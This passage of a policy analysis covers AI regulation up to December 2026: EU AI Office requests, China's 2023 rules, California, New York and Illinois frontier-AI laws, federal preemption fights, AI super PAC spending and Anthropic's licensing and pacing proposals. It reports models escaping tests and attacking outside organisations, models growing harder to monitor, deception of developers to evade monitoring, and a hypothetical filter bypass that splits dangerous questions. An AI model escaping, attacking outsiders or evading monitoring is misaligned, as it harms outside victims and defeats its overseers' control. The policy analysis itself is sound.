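The AI Office already had incidents to investigate. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic said that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

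The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the office wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many developers had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none, a year after they were first required to publish one.

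By 9 October the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The office asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

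As of 6 December 2026 the Commission had not fined any model developer under the Act or opened a formal case against one. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January.

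Four months is not long for a new regulator, and a hasty case might fail in court. Even a well-prepared first case could be hard to win, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on sale, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether the Act applies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission could reply that a developer has to assess a model's risks throughout its life, and that an escape shows the developer did this badly. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing "in real world conditions", though legislators probably had planned trials in mind.

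If the companies' lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap. Legislators wrote the exemption to protect laboratory work that could not hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but in the summer of 2026 models attacked outsiders before their developers had finished testing them. A developer might also use a powerful model internally for months without selling it, and the Commission's strongest power, taking a model off the market, would not stop that use.

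Several advocacy groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, also warns that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A company that understated its training compute could avoid the safety duties altogether. The signatories want the EU to be able to check such declarations, which would take more than 36 people.

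### China's measures of 2023

China regulated generative AI much faster, though its first attempt was also badly timed. On 25 November 2022, it published rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images and sound) that required companies to label such content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, considers the rules an example of rapid obsolescence because they could not deal with the effects of mass adoption and even their terminology became outdated.

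That seems too harsh. The labelling rules took effect in January 2023, more than three years before the EU's equivalent, and people still want to know whether a video is real. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could also build on them. It published draft measures for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies whose services could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. At the end of August, the first companies to get clearance, including Baidu, opened their chatbots to the public.

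The regulator had to relax several requirements between April and August. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, which nobody training on billions of web pages could do. In the final version, the regulator instead asked them to take effective measures to improve the data's quality. It also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and exempted companies that develop AI without offering it to the public. Writing the rules quickly led to an unworkable draft, but the regulator corrected it within four months because it did not have to persuade a legislature.

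Europe lacks most of the conditions that allowed this. In China, the regulator and six other agencies issued the measures without a vote in parliament. Companies could comment on the draft, but they had no opposition party to lobby and little prospect of overturning the result in court. The government also had an urgent political motive. The measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and an existing system of censorship made both the aim and the method familiar. China's record shows how quickly a government can control what chatbots tell the public, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly one could write rules to prevent an AI system from escaping a test, which the 2023 measures were not designed to do.

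### The four dates

| | EU duties for general-purpose models | EU duties for high-risk uses | China's generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | By 2022, when EU governments were discussing the gap | February 2020 at the latest, when the Commission published a white paper on AI | November 2022 at the latest, when China published its deep synthesis rules |
| Rule proposed | December 2022 | April 2021 | April 2023 |
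| Rule binding | August 2025 | December 2027 for the first systems | August 2023 |
| First enforced | Not by 6 December 2026 | Not yet binding | August 2023, through checks before public release |

If the EU does not postpone the first high-risk duties again, they will have taken six years and eight months to go from proposal to binding rule, four months longer than the GDPR took. They will start to apply more than two years after the duties for general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal.

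## American state laws and the federal attempts to override them

China could fix a badly drafted AI rule in four months because no legislature had to agree. In the United States, a state rule on frontier AI needs approval from the legislature and the governor, and since 2025 politicians in Washington have also tried to cancel such rules. Three states have still passed them. Congress has not overridden those state laws or passed its own.

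### SB 1047, the bill California's governor vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. The cost test reassured start-ups and universities, but it would have narrowed the law over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $160 million in 2024 would cost $80 million in 2026, and the law would not cover the resulting model even though it was just as dangerous.

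Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills many people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model. According to the California Legislature, an outside auditor would also have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have demanded the full report.

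The attorney general could sue a developer whose violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. A $100 million fine would deter a company that stood to gain $83 million by skipping a test only if the company thought its chance of being fined was above 83%. Most skipped tests do no visible harm, so the real chance would usually be far lower.

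Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill. Its defenders pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to test for severe risks, so the bill mostly required them to do what they had promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than a single state, should make the rules for frontier models.

Critics also worried about the bill's effect on developers who publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and the original developer cannot shut down the copies. Legislators amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. They also made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. These changes answered part of the objection, but removing a model's safeguards usually costs far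 less than $10 million, so the original developer would still have been responsible for many changes made by strangers.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. The first objection is reasonable, but acting on the second would have led California towards the EU's original proposal, which regulated uses and so did not cover general-purpose models.

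### What SB 53 requires

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and puts most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom's objection to singling out the largest models also applies to SB 53, but the new law demands less of their developers. It dropped the outside audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the fines based on training costs.

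A company above the revenue limit must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Whenever the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model, including a summary of its risk assessments.

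Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. This reporting requirement applies even if the developer uses a model for months without selling it, a case the EU's AI Act may not cover.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (McGuireWoods, 2025). From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary each year. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

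The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 injured nobody, so the companies could argue that they had no duty to report them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs better information about serious incidents.

SB 53 gives more help to employees. A company may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, or make them sign agreements to stay silent. It must also set up an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and brief its directors every quarter. According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, the protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern to METR might have no protection under SB 53, even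 if the company had invited METR in.

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count a continuing violation, so if a company released an untested model and left it on sale for 90 days, a court might find one violation or 90.

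A company can still revise its framework if it publishes the change and the reason for it within 30 days, but it now breaks the law if it leaves a promise on its website and ignores it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The final version cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on risky releases. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

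Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it was law by October. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the legislature | September 2025 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025, with changes | By October 2026 |
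| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required |

New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. This may be its most useful addition, because an office with its own staff can look for violations that California's attorney general might learn about only from press reports.

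*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The history also supports a less optimistic reading, because California and New York both started with bills that could have kept a dangerous model off the market but enacted laws without that power. Under these laws, a company whose tests show an unacceptable risk must follow its own framework, which it wrote and may amend. If the framework permits the release, the state cannot use these laws to stop it.

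None of this has been tested in court. California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. New York's law does not apply until January 2027. The absence of cases in California could mean that companies are complying or that nobody is able to detect violations.

### Washington tries to stop the states

While the states were writing these laws, Republicans in Congress were trying to prevent them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering federal rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That November, Republican lawmakers tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement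 of AI laws*), but this attempt also failed.

President Donald Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal money for broadband. But a president cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal one. A conflict is hard to show because Congress has not passed a federal AI law.

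The dispute reached the courts, and Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026) describes Colorado as the test case. Colorado's 2024 law deals with discrimination by automated systems, for example in hiring, so a federal victory there would not necessarily affect a law about catastrophic risk.

The threat of lawsuits did not deter the states much. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that, six months after the order, states were regulating AI increasingly often. They had moved from broad laws, several of which governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed as too onerous, to narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots for children and employers' use of AI. Those governors may have done more than the White House to limit regulation.

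On 1 June 2026 Trump signed an order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, that created a voluntary review in which the government can examine a new model for up to 30 days before its release. Officials finalised the testing framework in August, but CBS News reported in September that they had still not published it, so outsiders could not judge whether the tests were demanding. The review is weaker than even the drug law of 1938, because developers can decline to take part, and those that take part can presumably release the model whatever the government finds.

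### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Three days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Unlike the moratorium, it also contained federal rules.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes three provisions on catastrophic risk in the proposed federal law. Section 102 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and a role close to that of a regulator. Section 111 would require frontier developers to publish information and report incidents, much as California and New York do. Section 112 would have independent companies audit developers regularly under CAISI's supervision.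 California's SB 1047 also included an audit requirement, which SB 53 left out.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the frontier provisions closely follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company already complying with those laws would therefore have had little new to do except prepare for the audits.

It is less clear how much state law the draft would have overridden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* mentions recent state measures on advertising, chatbots, deepfakes and the largest AI models, and says the draft would not override them. If so, the preemption would mostly have prevented new state laws. This uncertainty could lead to years of lawsuits, because a company accused of breaking a state law would have a strong incentive to argue that the federal law had overridden it.

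The draft drew criticism from several directions, including from a safety group that said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the same week, OpenAI published its own plan, which called for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would suit OpenAI, which already has to follow the state laws, but it would also extend those laws to the whole country.

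According to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI by September but had no quick way to do it. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The draft had not become law by early December. In October, Democratic senator Maria Cantwell proposed a separate framework for frontier AI.

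### Whether Congress should preempt the states

Supporters of preemption argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow even when each one is sensible. If 20 states pass laws on AI in hiring, and complying with each costs a company $50,000, the total is $1 million. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $5 million, but 0.002% for a company with sales of $50 billion. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* calls such fragmentation "a tax on experimentation". The burden would probably fall hardest on small companies, as the burden of the GDPR seems to have fallen on small app developers.

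There is also a democratic argument for overriding state laws. A developer cannot easily sell one model in California and another in Ohio, so it will probably follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. Voters in Ohio then live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. At a 2025 House hearing whose title warned of "Californication", Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, said Congress should act promptly to create a national framework, for the sake of growth, small businesses and national security. The federal government can also judge some risks better than a state can, because it has classified intelligence about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

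In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono argues that Cantwell's framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced the state laws. A federal law that left them in place would give companies one more set of rules to follow.

These arguments are strong for AI in general but much weaker for frontier models. A start-up with sales of $5 million is far below the revenue threshold in SB 53, and the companies above it can afford lawyers in three states. The three laws are also similar enough that one safety framework could probably satisfy all of them with small changes.

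Counts of state AI laws can also exaggerate the burden on companies. The Institute for Family Studies examined 276 state AI laws. Some only funded research through a state budget, and others banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children, which no respectable company would want to do in any state.

The best case against preemption is that it would remove the only binding American rules on frontier models, and Congress might never replace them. The ten-year moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them, much as Congress did with derivatives in 2000. States can also correct their mistakes faster than Congress. California took one year to replace a vetoed bill with one its governor would sign, while Congress passed no rules for frontier models that year or the next.

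If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates that METR's data suggest, it would grow about 35-fold during a three-year preemption of state laws. A federal law written for the models of 2026 might be badly out of date by then. But a preemption that expires forces Congress to revisit the subject, and companies that wanted it renewed would have to offer something in exchange.

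Both sides could accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough. A law with regular audits and a well-funded regulator could protect people better than three state laws that depend on companies' own frameworks, and it would cover the other 47 states. The case for giving up the state laws depends on what Congress enacts at the same time. A promise to write federal rules later is worth much less, because companies have less reason to want a federal law once the state laws are gone. Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states add to it. That would protect the public if Congress later did nothing, but companies would still have to follow different laws in different states.

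### AI money in the 2026 elections

Both sides of this dispute spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, a political network that began in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, another network, started a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each has separate committees for supporting Democrats and Republicans. *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages from the writer Molly White's Citation Needed tracker, add up what the committees reported to the Federal Election Commission. The Public First figures date from shortly before the election.

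| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its committees | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million together), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | People who work at Anthropic ($3.2 million together) |
| Largest target | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

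Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and the Brockmans supplied about 93% of Leading the Future's money. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Public First's committees appear to have spent more than they raised, probably because committees must report large expenditures within a day or two but can report donations much later.

Public First's funding is harder to trace through the filings because its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, and the public does not know who gave most of the rest.

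Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million donation in July and said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may have less effect than it seems to, because a group that uses Anthropic's money for research and public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million in the network had come from donors other than Anthropic whom the nonprofit had not named.

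Leading the Future has also been accused of secrecy. Bloomberg reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, had filed a complaint against two Leading the Future committees, alleging that they sent more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies, hiding who finally received the money (Birnbaum, 2026).

#### The race in New York

The two networks fought hardest over New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary. Press accounts put the spending on his side as high as $19 million. That total covers three committees (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), so it is larger than the $13.2 million that the tracker attributes to Public First's network.

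Bores lost, although his supporters in the AI dispute had spent much more than his opponents. Leading the Future gained little from his defeat, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A trade group official told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. The magazine concluded that AI companies had so far got very little for their money.

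After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* in late October that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election, about $5 million, on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost.

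#### What the spending bought

A list of winners could make both networks look much more powerful than they are, because a group can build a winning record by giving money to candidates who were going to win anyway. By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed how this works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its overall success rate was above 90%, but it did about as well as chance in the races where money might have made a difference.

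We cannot tell from the results of the competitive races whether the money had influence either. Voters were angry about data centres and 2026 was a good year for Democrats, so a Republican with AI money could have lost for unrelated reasons. We would need to know how Graham would have done without the $5 million. The New York race is a little more informative because both networks treated it as a test of AI policy, but it was only one race with several candidates.

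Campaign money can also deter legislation without changing who wins. A legislator who watched a group spend $8.2 million against the co-author of an AI law might decide not to write one, and nobody can count the bills that were never introduced for this reason. White thinks that much of Fairshake's leverage came from this fear and that the fear has now diminished. According to Stan, even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

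The legislative record shows the industry's influence better than the elections do. Companies and their allies failed three times to get Congress to override the states. They did much better within the states, where California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and New York's governor had legislators weaken the RAISE Act before signing it. Neither outcome required a super PAC, and Leading the Future did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The governors may have been persuaded by the arguments, by the AI industry's value to their states, or by both. Stigler would have expected the industry's value to persuade them, but the public record does not show which reason did.

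### After the Democrats' victory

Democrats won control of Congress in November. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping them in key races. From January they can decide which AI bills reach a vote, but Trump can veto any that pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this division to favour light regulation, since many of the new members want strict rules and the administration does not. A bargain is possible because the industry and the White House are unlikely to get the preemption they want without Democratic votes, and Democrats are unlikely to get the federal duties they want for developers without the president's signature. The Obernolte-Trahan draft already has the outline of such a deal. Anthropic's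 proposal for a stricter federal regime could also be part of the negotiation.

But each side also has an alternative to a deal. Democrats may prefer to keep the state laws and wait for a new president in 2029. The White House can keep suing states and relying on voluntary reviews. If they cannot agree, SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois will remain the only American statutes written for frontier models.

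### The four dates

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | A federal law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk publicly known | July 2023 at the latest, when the White House commitments listed the main dangers | The same | The same |
| Rule proposed | February 2024, as SB 1047 | March 2025 | June 2026 at the latest |
| Rule binding | January 2026 | January 2027 | Not by early December 2026 |
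| First enforced | No known case by early December 2026 | Not yet binding | Not yet binding |

California took 23 months to go from the first proposal to a binding rule, despite a veto. The EU took 32 months for its duties on general-purpose models. California was faster partly because it dropped the strictest parts of SB 1047.

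## Proposals to test, license and block frontier models

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not let a state stop a release that the company's own safety framework permits. Several proposals would give a government that power. One of the most detailed comes from Anthropic (2026), which would itself be bound by it. The proposal, published in June 2026 and written mainly for the US federal government, would have outsiders evaluate the largest developers' models and let an agency act on their findings.

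Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained the timing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the proposal. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have missed the worst ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as SB 53. By mid-2026 Amodei thought that AI's ability to find weaknesses in software had made the danger plain, and that governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. His argument for the earlier delay resembles Rinehart's case for waiting, though he no longer thinks governments should wait.

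### What Anthropic proposed in June

The framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of California's.

Reaching that threshold is not very expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. Many companies could afford that, so small ones are exempt mainly because of the financial test. That test also exempts a company that earns $400 million from AI and spends $900 million on research, however dangerous its models are.

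Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development that could make any of the other three worse. They would publish a safety framework, a report every six months on the overall level of risk, and a "system card" describing the tests and abilities of each markedly more capable model they release. The report would also cover models a company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. The EU's AI Act may not apply to such models.

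Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to begin regular reviews by an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and question the company. It would then say in a published review whether it disagrees with the company's conclusions and whether the redactions were appropriate. The company could protect confidential information but generally could not stop the evaluator from criticising the company.

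A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. But the framework defines loss of control and deception about as narrowly as SB 53 does, so the attack on Hugging Face the following month might not have counted.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue, but Anthropic did not propose a percentage. For the hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue, a fine of 0.01% would be $5 million, far less than the $83 million it might gain by skipping a test.

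### One model, from test to court

Suppose this company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its tests show that the model can give a biology student substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The company adds a filter that stops 999 out of 1,000 dangerous requests in the company's own tests. It concludes that the remaining risk is low and publishes a system card. It releases the model on 1 March, which it can do without anyone's permission.

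The company's next risk report is due on 1 June, and an independent evaluator spends six weeks reviewing it. The evaluator discovers that splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts gets past the filter about half the time. On 15 July it publishes its finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the filter.

The agency now has to decide what to do. Under one of the safeguards that Anthropic suggests, it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if it found one of four violations:

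- The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The evaluator's finding meets the last condition. The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on further model releases until the company fixes the problem. In an extreme case, it could also seek to limit use of the model already on sale.

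Anthropic leaves legislators to decide how much power the agency has at this point. They could let the agency impose the restriction itself and give the company a fast appeal, or make the agency sue first. For emergencies, they could let a restriction take effect at once but lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The company would probably tell the judge that it had already repaired the filter, and the judge would need the evaluator to retest it.

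In this example the model was on sale for four and a half months before an outsider reported the problem. If the agency had to sue and the case took two months, the total would be six and a half months. The framework therefore works more like a product recall than drug approval, which keeps a new drug off the market until a regulator agrees. A recall fails if the company has published the model's weights, because no court can retrieve every copy. Legislators could require the evaluator's review before release, but a shortage of evaluators would delay every new model, even safe ones.

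### What Amodei added in November

After the incidents of the summer, Amodei proposed stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines the five principles mentioned earlier, and *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) summarises what they would involve. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the model. The government could block a training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks.

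In September Amodei suggested two ways a government could slow the development of frontier models. It could limit the computing power that companies use for research on more capable models, or block models that reach a given level of capability without matching improvements in safety. He now prefers the second, because it rewards a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that this comes close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent.

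The newest proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose its successor needs 180 days of work at the company's present pace, and the new model makes that work *k* times as fast. Without a wait, the work takes 180/*k* days. With a wait of *d* days, the company works at its present pace for the first *d* days, so the total is 180/*k* + *d*(1 − 1/*k*) days.

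| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 164 days | 165 days | 172 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 135 days |
| 5 times | 36 days | 47 days | 108 days |

The waiting period would slow research only slightly while AI contributes little to it, but would slow it much more once AI does most of the work, which is useful in a rule meant to prevent runaway progress. The real delay would probably be smaller than this suggests, because some of the work, such as the training run, takes a long time however capable the AI is. Companies could also use the waiting period for work that doesn't need the new model.

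Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which the new model may do safety and security research. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By the formula above, 14 days would add much less delay than the wait he wants in law. When AI makes research five times as fast, a 14-day wait adds 11 days, compared with 72 for a 90-day wait.

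OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. They want companies to share limits on how capable AI becomes and to raise those limits only as they prove their safeguards. But according to Parekh, they did not propose a role for government, a waiting period or any enforcement.

### Other ways to control a model

Anthropic's proposals combine several approaches that others have put forward separately. They differ mainly in who would notice a breach and what would happen next.

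| Approach | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Sanction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before training | An agency, from the company's plans and later inspections | The agency | No training, or loss of the licence | Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet |
| New expert agency | The agency's own inspectors | The agency, subject to appeal | Fines, recalls and bans | It takes years to build and may depend on the companies' knowledge |
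| Regulatory markets | Private evaluators that the government has approved | The evaluator, under government supervision | Loss of the evaluator's approval | Evaluators may attract clients by being lenient |
| Strict liability and compulsory insurance | Injured people and insurers | Courts, and insurers when they set prices | Damages, higher premiums or no cover | A catastrophe can cost more than anyone can pay |
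| Existing law | Existing agencies and injured people | The same agencies and the courts | Whatever the older law provides | The law may not fit |

In May 2023, Altman proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could take the licence away. Of these approaches, only a licence before training is designed to act before a company has a model that could escape or be stolen. The agency would have to judge the company's security and its predictions about the model. Those predictions can have some basis, since *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that developers can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. The agency could also grant licences in stages, with permission for a larger training run depending on the results of a smaller one. It would still need a way to find companies that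 trained without applying.

A new expert agency could hire people who understand the technology and let them specialise. Ramzanali and Lenhart want one that also handles competition and data protection, whereas Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But even the FAA, with decades of experience, depended on Boeing to explain what the 737 MAX's software did. A new AI agency would start with less knowledge, and AI changes faster than aviation.

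Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets in 2019 to get around the shortage of expertise in government. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking models, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that let the risk rise too high. Unlike the representatives who certified the 737 MAX, these regulators would not be the manufacturer's own employees.

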